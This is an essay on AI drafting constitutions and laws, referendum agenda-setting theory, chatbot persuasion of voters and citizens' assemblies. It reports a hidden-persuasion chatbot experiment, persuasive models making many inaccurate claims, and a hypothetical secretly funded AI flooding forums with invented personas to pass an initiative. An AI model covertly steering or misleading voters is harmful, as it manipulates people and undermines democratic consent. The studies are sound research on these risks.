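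The draft for the Greatest Generation, born between 1901 and 1924, keeps the present institutions. The draft for Generation Z replaces the Senate with a House of Regions, which represents regions of equal population, and limits the president to one six-year term. The draft for Generation Alpha adds a third legislative chamber, the People's Council. The drafts also differ on how a country should adopt a constitution. The Greatest Generation's draft calls for a year of public discussion before ratification, while Generation X's puts the debate before the drafting, as The Fulcrum reported in a later instalment.

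But no generation wrote these drafts. In The Fulcrum's *Part III*, Breslin and Gunnels write that members of Generation Alpha believe the old system has failed them and would prefer three chambers. The oldest members of that generation, born in 2013, were about twelve at the time. The drafts record ChatGPT's picture of each generation, which may draw heavily on stereotypes. This is harmless as a way to start a conversation between grandparents and grandchildren, but it would be a serious error in real constitution-making, because a people doesn't exercise constituent power when an AI guesses its wishes, even if the guess is good.

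Sometimes the model's own values are easier to see. In April 2024, Christian Green, a scholar of law and religion, asked ChatGPT for a Louisiana constitution with a strong executive, limited judicial independence, and restricted abortion and voting rights, and it refused. Green was only pretending to want such a document and found the refusal reassuring, but she wondered in Canopy Forum who had told the AI that these were fundamental rights, and suspected it of "smuggled-in values". She entered her original request twice in June 2025. One answer stressed constitutional limits on the executive, and the other described a hypothetical text with the features she had requested, with a disclaimer. A human adviser who refused such a request one year and complied the next would have to explain the change.

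Differences in emphasis are harder to notice than a refusal. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) set out to count them. They held forty simulated conventions to write a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each convention, one language model played all the delegates, including an idealist, a libertarian, an expert on digital rights and, in half the sessions, an adversary called the Hegemon. The delegates made proposals, debated and voted, and the same model played a secretary who compiled the text. Models from six families produced 627 clauses.

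Nearly all the drafts shared a core, including protection against arbitrary termination and a right to due process, but each model family had a recognisable emphasis. Half the clauses from Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 percent of those from GPT-OSS. Prohibitions and protections against harm made up about 20 percent of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini, but about 8 percent of those from Mistral and Z-AI. A convention that picked one of these models as its drafter would have partly decided what the constitution emphasised before anybody proposed a clause.

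The drafts also sounded more complete than they were. Of 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who could order it. Another 27 required due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to conduct it. Anyone relying on such a clause would have nowhere to take their case. Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that their debate format may have left little room for courts and remedies, so better instructions might have helped.

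The digital rights expert supplied 36 percent of the clauses that could be traced to a delegate, while most of the others supplied around 15 percent each. This happened because the software ran the delegates in alphabetical order by file name, an accident of programming that meant the expert always spoke first. In two of the model families, the Hegemon voted for everything, although its role was to oppose. A reader could not have detected either fault from the finished constitution.

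Humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 constitutions. The instructions described humans as visitors to a world that belonged to the agents, so this is less alarming than it sounds. It supports a narrower conclusion by Ricaud and Galushko, that accountability to humans won't appear unless somebody asks for it. If the committee in the deadlocked parliament forgets to mention minorities, language rights or a way to reverse the reform, it shouldn't count on the AI to add them.

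### Laws that AI has written

AI has drafted ordinary law for actual use, not only as an exercise. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged, without telling any of his 35 colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and the council passed it unanimously. Rosário disclosed ChatGPT's role only after the ordinance had taken effect, and said the council would not even have voted on it if he had done so earlier. By his account, ChatGPT had also added ideas he hadn't asked for, such as a thirty-day deadline for the city to replace a meter.

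An elected councillor chose the aim and an elected council adopted the text, so in Rousseau's terms nothing went wrong. The secrecy is still troubling, because councillors who read a colleague's proposal may reasonably assume that he has thought about each clause. They might have looked harder at the deadline if they had known that he hadn't written it. The Costa Rican lawmakers who submitted a bill written by ChatGPT that year announced its origin, which gave their colleagues the chance to examine it with that in mind.

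The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI suggest amendments to its laws. The system is meant to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services, and to track the laws' effects. Rousseau's safeguard, that the people must approve the laws a lawgiver drafts, is weak there because the country's only national assembly is advisory and citizens elect just half its members. An AI that proposes laws in this system advises rulers who already hold power, and gives the public no more say than before.

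Politicians in the United States have disclosed using AI for several bills. NPR lists an Arizona bill on political deepfakes, a New York bill on tenants' access to rental agreements, and part of a federal bill by the California congressman Ro Khanna. In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, responded by proposing to amend the state constitution so that AI could not replace human decision-making in lawmaking. Any law made with AI in place of human judgement would be invalid, but lawmakers could still use AI for research, comparison and summaries. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then the approval of voters, which is partly why Krell chose it over an ordinary bill.

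Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human judgement. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule has to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. In the Porto Alegre ordinance, Rosário decided that residents shouldn't pay for stolen meters, the thirty-day deadline apparently came from ChatGPT, and the council approved both. Under a vague rule, a court might strike down the deadline, the whole ordinance or nothing. A strict rule would also encourage lawmakers to hide their use of AI, as Rosário did. It might be easier to require them to disclose AI drafting and defend each clause in their own words.

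Legislative staff draft many bills, and lobbyists supply others that lawmakers adopt with few changes. If a bill written by a lobbyist can become a legitimate law, then a bill written by an AI can't be illegitimate merely because no legislator wrote it. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in legislation, but he also fears that lawmakers who rely on it too much will stop thinking problems through.

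### What sets an AI apart from a foreign jurist

Foreign advice on constitutions is now routine enough that Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies has published an evaluation of it, *External Support to Constitution Building Processes* (Saunders, Carl and colleagues, 2024). One of its writers was associated with International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation active in this field, and the team disclosed this to everyone who took part in its discussions. People know how to handle a human adviser with interests. They can ask who pays her, read her earlier work, and dismiss her.

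When an AI drafts a constitution, the first of these questions leads to the company that made it. Engel warns that the more governments use such models to make rules, the more legislative power will shift to private firms. Apart from France's Mistral, he says, all the serious competitors come from the United States or China, and nobody outside knows how far those governments influence the design. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier 2026) describes how the US federal government has used executive orders, purchasing rules and legal action to try to determine the values that models express. A country that asked an American model for a constitution could therefore receive some of the US government's preferences without any American official visiting. It might not know where those preferences came from, whereas Japan's cabinet in 1946 knew it was dealing with American officials.

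Engel and his colleagues tested whether instructions could override a model's values, after finding that leading models disagreed about sacrificing one person to save five. They told the models to reason from duties, to reason from the greatest total benefit, or to balance the two. Gemini followed the instructions readily, and Mistral did to some extent. Llama's answers barely changed, and it was hard to get Claude to decide on grounds of total benefit. These were earlier models and the dilemmas were far from constitutional law, but a drafting committee shouldn't assume that a model will adopt the country's values just because it is told to.

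Models can also have the opposite weakness and agree too easily. For *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two real cases as Supreme Court justices, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. They put each question in four ways. When given no method of interpretation, both models said that the Constitution forbids bans on abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb. When told to follow the original public meaning of the text, both said that it doesn't. When given a longer description of the same method, which stressed how often the original meaning is unclear, both switched back. The researchers then gave the models standard counterarguments, and both reversed themselves all eight times.

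Coan and Surden offer this as an illustration, not a robust experiment, and today's models may be steadier than those of 2024. The two models agreed with each other under every framing, but disagreed on whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes, would keep out the governor of Colorado. One read "soldier" literally and the other didn't. Coan and Surden derive a "law of conservation of judgment" from such cases, which holds that using a model moves value judgements in constitutional law rather than removing them. They may move from the judge to the person who words the question, for instance, or into the model's training. In a constitutional convention, an unelected official who writes the prompts could become one of the most powerful members.

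The number of advisers matters too. Hundreds of jurists advise on constitutions, and they disagree, but a few AI models could soon be advising most of the world. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that a team in San Francisco determined the values of Claude, which people use in dozens of countries. Albert, Frazier and Hélène Landemore belong to a working group that studies the documents setting out AI models' values. The group's research agenda, published in Lawfare, also starts from the fact that few people control the leading models.

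Countries have shared drafters before. As Britain's colonies became independent, many received a bill of rights based on Nigeria's, which drew on the European Convention on Human Rights. Copying lets courts learn from one another's experience with the same words. But if dozens of countries take their electoral formulas from one model, an error in its reasoning will affect them all, and the error will be harder to discover because there will be fewer different systems to compare. Ricaud and Galushko suggest that asking models from several companies could reduce the risk.

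Gilad Abiri thinks AI lacks legitimate authority partly because people can't see how it reasons and partly because it doesn't belong to any political community. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2025) proposes a more direct remedy, in which citizens help write the principles that govern AI systems. A country that wanted an AI to draft its constitution could start this way, but it would soon run into Rousseau's circle again. Citizens would need a fair procedure for settling deep disagreements before they could agree on the AI's principles, and they wanted a constitution largely to provide such a procedure.

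An AI has one advantage over any jurist in that a committee can question it thousands of times. The committee can vary the wording, change the stated values, swap the names of the parties, and see which recommendations stay the same. Coan and Surden found that models gave more useful answers when asked for several perspectives and the assumptions behind each, instead of a verdict. The deadlocked parliament's committee could ask three different models for five electoral systems and the assumptions behind each, and publish every prompt. If the 5 percent threshold appeared only when the prompt put stable government first, the regional party would know to argue about whether stable government should come first.

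## Is a popular vote enough to make a design legitimate?

However the committee uses its AI, it could put the finished electoral system to a referendum, but a yes vote might not be enough to make the system legitimate. Many people would say that it is enough, whoever designed the system. Someone who signs a contract has to keep it even if a stranger wrote it, and Rousseau thought much the same about a lawgiver's laws. But courts release people from contracts if the other side misled them or left them no real choice, and the same can happen to voters. A further problem is that a referendum, unlike a contract, binds people who voted against the design.

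### Take it or leave it

In most referendums, voters can only accept or reject a proposal that somebody else has written. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this gives the proposer, whom they call the agenda setter. In their model, the setter makes one proposal on a single issue, and the status quo continues if voters reject it. Voters prefer positions closer to their own.

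Suppose the issue is how closely a parliament's seats should match its votes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The present system is at 20. The median voter, who has half the electorate on each side of her, is at 50, so she prefers any proposal between 20 and 80 to the present system. An agenda setter who wants the closest possible match can propose 79. Everybody whose favourite position is above 49.5 votes yes, and the proposal passes, even though a majority would have preferred any position from 22 to 78, none of which was on the ballot.

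The worse the status quo, the more power the setter has. If the present system stood at 40, nothing above 60 could pass, but if it stood at 5, a proposal of 94 would. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, and if it is bad enough, they will approve one that every one of them thinks costs too much. The deadlocked parliament has gone two years without a budget, so voters may accept almost any system that promises them a government.

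A typical setter in the model is a school superintendent who sincerely believes that schools need more money. An AI's draft can be biased even if the AI wants nothing. If its training or the committee's instructions give more weight to proportionality than voters would, the draft will too, and a yes-or-no vote won't correct this bias unless it is large enough to make the median voter prefer the present system.

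The model assumes that the setter knows what voters want, and real drafters often don't. In 2020, 78 percent of Chilean voters asked for a new constitution. Two years later, 62 percent rejected a draft from a convention dominated by the left, and in 2023 about 56 percent rejected one from a council dominated by the right. Chile kept the constitution that dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. Both drafts seem to have been further from the center than the median voter would accept. An AI that predicted votes well could have told either body how far from the center a draft could be and still pass. Chile would then have had a new constitution, but not necessarily one near the middle. Better predictions therefore make a referendum a weaker check on the drafter. DeepMind's Democratic AI at least had to win votes against a strong rival rule, whereas a draft constitution may only have to beat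 a status quo that most people dislike.

Rosenthal himself later wrote in the summary of *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". In the model, for instance, there is no campaign and everybody votes. But even without these assumptions, a yes vote shows only that voters prefer the draft to what they have now. They might have preferred a different draft that wasn't on the ballot.

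Amendments would weaken the setter. If any member of parliament could amend the draft before the referendum, one would propose 70, which beats 79, and another would propose 60. This would continue until the draft reached 50, which no other position can beat. Rival drafts on the same ballot would have a similar effect, because each team would gain votes by moving towards the middle. In 1992 New Zealand asked its voters whether they wanted to change the electoral system and which of four alternatives they preferred. The winning alternative ran against the old system in a second referendum a year later.

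Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to barriers that keep other people from offering alternatives. AI lowers those barriers. A small party that could never afford a team of constitutional lawyers can now produce a complete rival draft in an afternoon. This seems to me one of the best arguments for using AI in constitution-making. But the drafts have to come from people who want different things, because five drafts that one committee obtained from one model might all be close to 79.

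Amendments help only if more than one person can propose them. Suppose three regions receive 30 million each from a national fund, and a minister who wants the money for the capital controls every proposal. She first offers two regions 35 million each and the third nothing, which leaves 20 million for the capital. The two regions outvote the third. Next she offers the first region nothing, the second 36 million and the third 1 million, and the second and third vote yes. Finally she offers the first region 1 million, the second nothing and the third 2 million. The first and third accept because each gains a million. After three majority votes, the capital has 87 million of the 90.

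These regions looked only one vote ahead, but foresight would not necessarily have protected them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that when policies can vary in enough ways, as when people divide money, an agenda setter who makes successive proposals always gets her favourite outcome. This holds even if voters anticipate her later proposals and she can't commit to them in advance. If an AI monitored an electoral law and regularly suggested updates, whoever controlled the AI would be in the minister's position, unless others could suggest updates too.

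### Asking a chatbot about the ballot

The median voter can reject a proposal at 81 only if she knows where it stands. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters know the status quo better than the proposal and aren't sure what the proposer wants. Credible endorsements can make up for some of this ignorance. California's 1988 ballot had five competing measures on car insurance, and Lupia later found that voters who knew only which ones the insurance industry favoured voted much like those who knew the details. This shortcut works because voters know what insurers want, but few could say which outcomes a chatbot's recommendations tend to favour.

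In October 2026, 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Some wanted help deciding how to vote, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes.

AI services do not yet answer voters' questions reliably. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers from seven services. Its report with Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes large differences between services and between questions in English and in Spanish. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists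 Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises NPR's coverage, adds that 5.9 percent contained errors that could make somebody miss a deadline or skip a required step. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Voters could check these answers against official sources, but they would find it much harder to notice a mistake about how a 5 percent threshold will change the party system, because there is no official answer to look up.

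A chatbot can also change what people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In the first experiment, which used an older version, about 40 percent of the effect remained a month later.

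Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Instructing the model to give plenty of facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most effective techniques would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. They also expect that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

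The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and those that make the most claims also make more mistakes. So it may be possible to build an explainer that is both accurate and persuasive.

Voters may be easier to persuade on ballot measures than on candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers ran the same kind of experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, with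 500 participants according to Scientific American. Views shifted by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. People had presumably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, and most have probably thought even less about how to allocate list seats, so they may be easier still to persuade on that.

Human campaigners would struggle to match AI at persuading voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed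 and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Opponents of a draft could use AI too, but this would offset the advantage only if their model were about as good.

These were paid participants whom the researchers had assigned to a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use by giving 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote on a ballot measure. The hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among participants who had used an ordinary chatbot until the end of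 the study, a single openly persuasive conversation then shifted it by 21 points.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40 percent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. In a referendum campaign, a voter who asks a chatbot what the new electoral system would do has raised the subject herself, so the low figure is little reassurance. The 21 points may not apply to her either, since a chatbot explaining a reform wouldn't normally be told to persuade. In a side experiment closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they told either to present it favourably or to weigh its advantages and disadvantages. The favourable version had almost half the effect of the open persuasion, and 60 percent of that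 effect remained three weeks later. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a modest slant in an explanation can matter.

### When the drafter explains the draft

Persuasion alone doesn't invalidate consent. Voters who change their minds because they heard true and relevant facts are better informed than before. But voters may hear only the facts that favour one side, along with some false claims they can't recognise as false.

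This is more likely if the system that drafted the design also explains it. Without anyone intending it, a model that gave proportionality a lot of weight in the draft will probably also describe it favorably to a voter who asks, and a model that overlooked how many voters the threshold would leave unrepresented may not mention the problem.

Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 1995, in a case brought by Patricia McKenna, that the government may not spend public money to promote one side in a referendum, even if it supports the proposed amendment. By the same reasoning, a publicly funded AI model that explains a draft to voters should not belong to the body that wrote it. An independent commission could offer voters several models from different companies, including one instructed to make the best case against the draft, and have people check the models' most common claims.

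Disclosure would help too, but voters who know that the explainer also wrote the draft might discount what it tells them, including the parts that are true. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

In some countries AI could also start the process. A citizens' initiative lets a group that collects enough signatures force a public vote on its own proposal. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, warns that AI makes such initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law, organising the signatures and persuading voters. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded AI finds widespread anxiety about immigration and drafts an initiative for mass deportation. It gathers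 the signatures within days and fills online forums with supportive posts from invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. Citizens formally proposed and adopted the law, but Altman asks whether this would be a triumph of direct democracy or a catastrophic failure.

AI can certainly draft the text, but personal targeting added less than a point in the British experiments, and hidden persuasion had almost no effect in the American one. None of these experiments tested a crowd of fake neighbours who make a fringe opinion look like common sense, which might work much better than a single chatbot. Signatures would also be weaker evidence of public support. A hundred thousand of them used to show that many volunteers cared enough to collect them in person, but a cheap automated campaign shows mainly that somebody paid for it. On the other hand,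 cheaper initiatives would let more people challenge a government's monopoly on proposals. Altman would still allow AI in the process, but recommends watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

Even a well-informed vote may not be free. In 1958 France put a new constitution to its African territories and said that any territory voting no would become independent at once, without French help. Only Guinea voted no, and France withdrew its officials, who took equipment with them, even the telephones. Because of France's threat, nobody can tell from the yes votes elsewhere how many people liked the constitution. No one is threatening the voters of the deadlocked country, but the prospect of another two years without a budget would also put heavy pressure on them to vote yes. The parties could reduce that pressure by passing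 an emergency budget before the referendum. In the setter model, this would improve the status quo and leave the drafter less room to depart from what voters want.

### Who chose the rule for choosing?

Suppose 56 percent of voters nationwide approve the new electoral system, but 70 percent of voters in the regional party's heartland reject it. The system passes if it needs only a national majority, but fails if it also needs a majority in every region. Somebody has to choose the rule before the vote, and that choice may decide the result.

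Drafters have sometimes chosen the ratification rule themselves. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, any change needed the agreement of all thirteen state legislatures. The 1787 Philadelphia convention wrote into its draft constitution that approval by special conventions in nine states would be enough to establish it among those states. An AI asked for a complete constitution will probably include a ratification clause too, and a committee might adopt it without much thought.

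The country could vote on the ratification rule first, but that vote would need its own rule, and so would any vote on that rule. In 2006 Florida's voters adopted a rule that their own vote would not have satisfied. They raised the majority required to amend the state constitution from 50 to 60 percent, with just under 58 percent in favor.

Economists have asked which voting rules would at least survive a vote on whether to keep them. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson reduce a constitution to two voting rules, one for ordinary business and one for changing the constitution, though the two may be identical. They call a constitution self-stable if the society would not vote to change it under its own rules. In their model, members don't know which issues will come up, but each knows how often they are likely to want change.

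A hypothetical council of nine needs five votes for everything, including changes to its own rules. Four reformers each expect to support 90 percent of future proposals, and five cautious members each expect to support 30 percent. Members decide independently, and each wants only to get their way as often as possible. The table shows how often they would get their way under the present threshold of five votes and under a threshold of seven.

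| Votes needed | Each reformer gets their way | Each cautious member gets their way | Average member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Seven | 21% | 74% | 50% |

The five cautious members have exactly enough votes to replace simple majority rule with the seven-vote rule, so they do. Switching back would take seven votes, but only the four reformers want to. The seven-vote rule is therefore self-stable, although the average member gets their way less often under it. The council could have avoided this by requiring six votes to change its rules while keeping five for ordinary business. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable constitution always exists, but that for many societies it must have a separate rule for amendments.

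Voters can also choose between voting rules. Koray and Slinko (2008), in *Self-selective social choice functions*, point out that people who know what each rule would produce will prefer the one whose result they like. The hundred voters who ranked candidates A, B and C elected A under plurality, B under pairwise comparison and C under a runoff. If they use plurality to choose between plurality and pairwise comparison, A's 40 supporters vote for plurality and the other 60, who prefer B to A, vote for pairwise comparison, which wins. If they use the runoff to choose between itself and pairwise comparison, the runoff loses by 65 to 35. But if they choose among all three at once, each rule picks itself, so a vote on which rule is right gives a different answer under each one.

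A rule is self-selective if it chooses itself over its rivals when people use it to choose a rule. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, considers rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everybody ranks first. He proves that such a rule is self-selective in every possible case only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship passes because the dictator can always choose the rule that gives her what she wants, which is her own.

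A rule can pass these tests without having any right to govern. A constitution that requires unanimous consent for any amendment is self-stable as long as one person benefits from it, even if everybody else hates it. Self-stability helps predict whether a constitution will last, and an AI could check thousands of drafts for it. But an AI told to find the most durable constitution might find one that people can't get rid of.

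Philosophers have tried to stop the regress in other ways. Rousseau thought that majority rule must rest on an agreement that was unanimous at least once. That would give majorities authority over people who later lose a vote, but no existing country began with such an agreement. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen traced the validity of each law to a higher one until he reached the first constitution, whose validity he thought lawyers have to presuppose. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a legal system's ultimate rule exists because officials accept and use it. Kelsen and Hart explain how lawyers can recognise valid law, but lawyers would recognise it in the same way under a government with no moral right to rule.

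Another way to end the regress is with an argument instead of a vote. If majority rule has authority because it treats people as equals, as Christiano's view suggests, nobody needs to have voted for it first. I find this the most convincing reply for a group whose membership is already settled, but it can't settle who belongs to the group. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings observed in 1956 that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. If the regional party's voters are a minority within one people, they lost fairly, but they may instead be a separate people, 70 percent of whom voted no.

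The American legal scholar Frank Michelman raised the regress problem against Habermas, who replied that a constitution is a project that each generation continues and corrects. On this view, a founding does not need a perfect procedure as long as people can later fix its mistakes. The four reformers on the council of nine might never get that chance. New Zealand's voters had one in 2011, when they voted on whether to keep the mixed electoral system they had adopted in 1993. About 58 percent chose to keep it, after five elections under it.

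## What have citizens' assemblies shown about redesigning political rules?

New Zealand's reform started with a commission of experts, but other places have asked ordinary people to design the rules. In a citizens' assembly, citizens chosen by lot study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Like an AI drafter, an assembly has no mandate from voters and presents them with a design they didn't help develop. Its record is therefore the closest human test of how the public treats such designs. The table also includes Iceland and Chile, where voters elected the drafters.

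| Body | Members | Time taken | Main proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 citizens chosen by lot | 11 months | Single transferable vote | 57.7% in favour in 2005, with 60% needed; 39.1% in 2009 |
| Ontario, 2006–07 | 103 citizens chosen by lot | 8 months | Mix of local and party-list seats | 36.9% in favour in 2007 |
| Ireland, 2013–14 | 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians, a chair | 14 months | Same-sex marriage | 62% in favour in 2015 |
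| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens chosen by lot, a chair | 18 months | Legal abortion | 66% in favour in 2018 |
| Iceland, 2011 | 25 elected citizens | 4 months | New constitution | 67% in favour in 2012; parliament never adopted it |
| Chile, 2021–22 | 155 elected members | 12 months | New constitution | 62% against in 2022 |
| Chile, 2023 | 51 elected members | 5 months | New constitution | 56% against in 2023 |

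### From British Columbia to Chile

In the Canadian province of British Columbia, the Liberals won the most votes in 1996 but lost the election, then won 77 of 79 seats in 2001 with 58 percent of the vote. The new Liberal government hired Gordon Gibson to design an assembly on electoral reform. He recalls that the government doubled the size he had recommended and sent roughly 16,000 letters to people on the voters' list, asking if they wanted to take part. Organisers drew one man and one woman from the volunteers in each district and added two Indigenous members.

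*An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Redekop, 2005) reports that the members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems, then held fifty public hearings with 383 presentations. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, which Ireland also uses. Under this system, voters in districts with several seats rank the candidates. If a candidate doesn't need a vote, it passes to that voter's next choice.

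The government had promised to put the assembly's proposal straight to a referendum, so the politicians who had won under the old system could not amend it. But they did set the threshold for passing it. The proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts and still failed, because it needed 60 percent of the whole vote. New Zealand had changed its electoral system in 1993 with 54 percent of the vote.

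Four years later, in 2009, the same proposal lost by more than 20 points. By then the province had held a more balanced election, maps showed how large the new districts would be, and both sides had public money for their campaigns. Many voters had probably forgotten the assembly. In 2018 the province voted again, this time on proportional systems that the government had selected, and 38.7 percent wanted change, almost the same share as in 2009. The assembly's proposal may therefore have gained few votes in 2009 from being the work of ordinary citizens.

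Ontario copied British Columbia's procedure closely but did much worse. Its assembly recommended 90 local seats and 39 seats filled from party lists, and opponents objected that parties would choose the list candidates. The public also knew little about the assembly, so it couldn't lend the proposal much credibility.

Ireland's assemblies are the best known because voters approved same-sex marriage and abortion on their recommendation. Neither change affected who holds power. The first Irish body also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never put this to a vote. It recommended letting younger people run for president too, but 73 percent of voters rejected the government's amendment to allow that. Ireland did set up an electoral commission in 2023, which the same body had recommended. A later assembly proposed changes to the constitution's articles on the family and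 care. The government rewrote the proposals, and voters rejected both of its amendments in 2024.

Iceland's draft constitution came closer to adoption than any of the proposals for electoral reform. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, about 950 people chosen by lot met for a day to discuss what a new constitution should contain. Voters then elected 25 people from 522 candidates to write it. The Supreme Court annulled the election over voting irregularities, but parliament appointed the winners as a council. The council published drafts online as it wrote and received thousands of comments.

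In the 2012 advisory referendum, two thirds of voters wanted parliament to use the draft as the basis for a constitution, on a turnout of 49 percent. Under the existing constitution, parliament must pass an amendment twice, with an election in between. It never passed the draft even once, and parties that had opposed the draft won the 2013 election. Some of the objections were serious. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that the new institutions could produce deadlock. But the draft would also have ended the extra weight of rural votes, and members of parliament owed their seats to the rules it would have replaced.

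Chile's drafters were elected, unlike the members of citizens' assemblies, but voters rejected both of their drafts. Turnout was just over 40 percent in the election for the first convention, when voting was voluntary, and about 85 percent in the referendum on its draft, when voting was compulsory. Many of the people who voted on the draft had therefore played no part in choosing who wrote it. An assembly chosen by lot could at least include people who don't vote.

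No assembly on this list has changed an electoral system. This is discouraging for the deadlocked parliament, though it isn't evidence that the designs were bad. Most of those who voted in British Columbia and Iceland supported the designs, but elected politicians controlled the last step, either by setting the threshold for passage or by deciding whether to act on the vote.

### People like me

In British Columbia, 57.7 percent of voters supported the single transferable vote, although few knew much about it. According to *Deliberation, information, and trust* (Cutler, Johnston and colleagues, 2009), judging an electoral system takes effort that many people can't or won't make, and the politicians who could judge it for them have interests of their own. Members of an assembly chosen by lot have time to study the question and don't have seats in the legislature to protect.

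Surveys during the 2005 campaign found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Some trusted the members as ordinary people like themselves, while others were more impressed by how much the members had learned. In the setter model's terms, the assembly controlled the agenda, but this is less of a risk to the median voter when the agenda setter has similar preferences.

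A survey of 1,018 people in Northern Ireland measured this feeling directly. Respondents learned about a one-day assembly on whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. They rated how much its members were like them at 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and politicians at 2.5. Those who saw the members as more like themselves were more willing to accept the outcome, even after the researchers allowed for whether they liked that outcome. The survey can't show that feeling similar to the members caused this willingness, because people who already like assemblies may also feel closer to their members.

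Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, Germann asked 1,308 people in Ireland to read about a fictional parliamentary decision on a universal basic income that always went against their own view. They thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, if an assembly that closely matched the population had recommended it. The improvement was about 60 percent of a standard deviation, which is large for such an experiment.

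When the assembly had 5 percentage points too many graduates, or too many people who initially disagreed with the reader, the gain in perceived fairness fell by about half. When people who disagreed with the reader were over-represented by 20 points, the gain disappeared. Real assemblies are often that unrepresentative, but the public seldom hears about it. Germann told his readers the exact figures, so the experiment may show what would happen if opponents of a proposal publicised such figures. In a Finnish experiment with 2,992 people, reading a citizens' jury's recommendations and reasons increased trust, while information about who had organised the jury and who sat on it made no difference.

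Governments can also lose the benefit by ignoring an assembly's recommendation. *Scaling Up* (2022), an earlier Irish experiment by Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova, found gains in perceived legitimacy mainly when the final decision followed the recommendation. It made no difference whether parliament or a referendum overruled the assembly.

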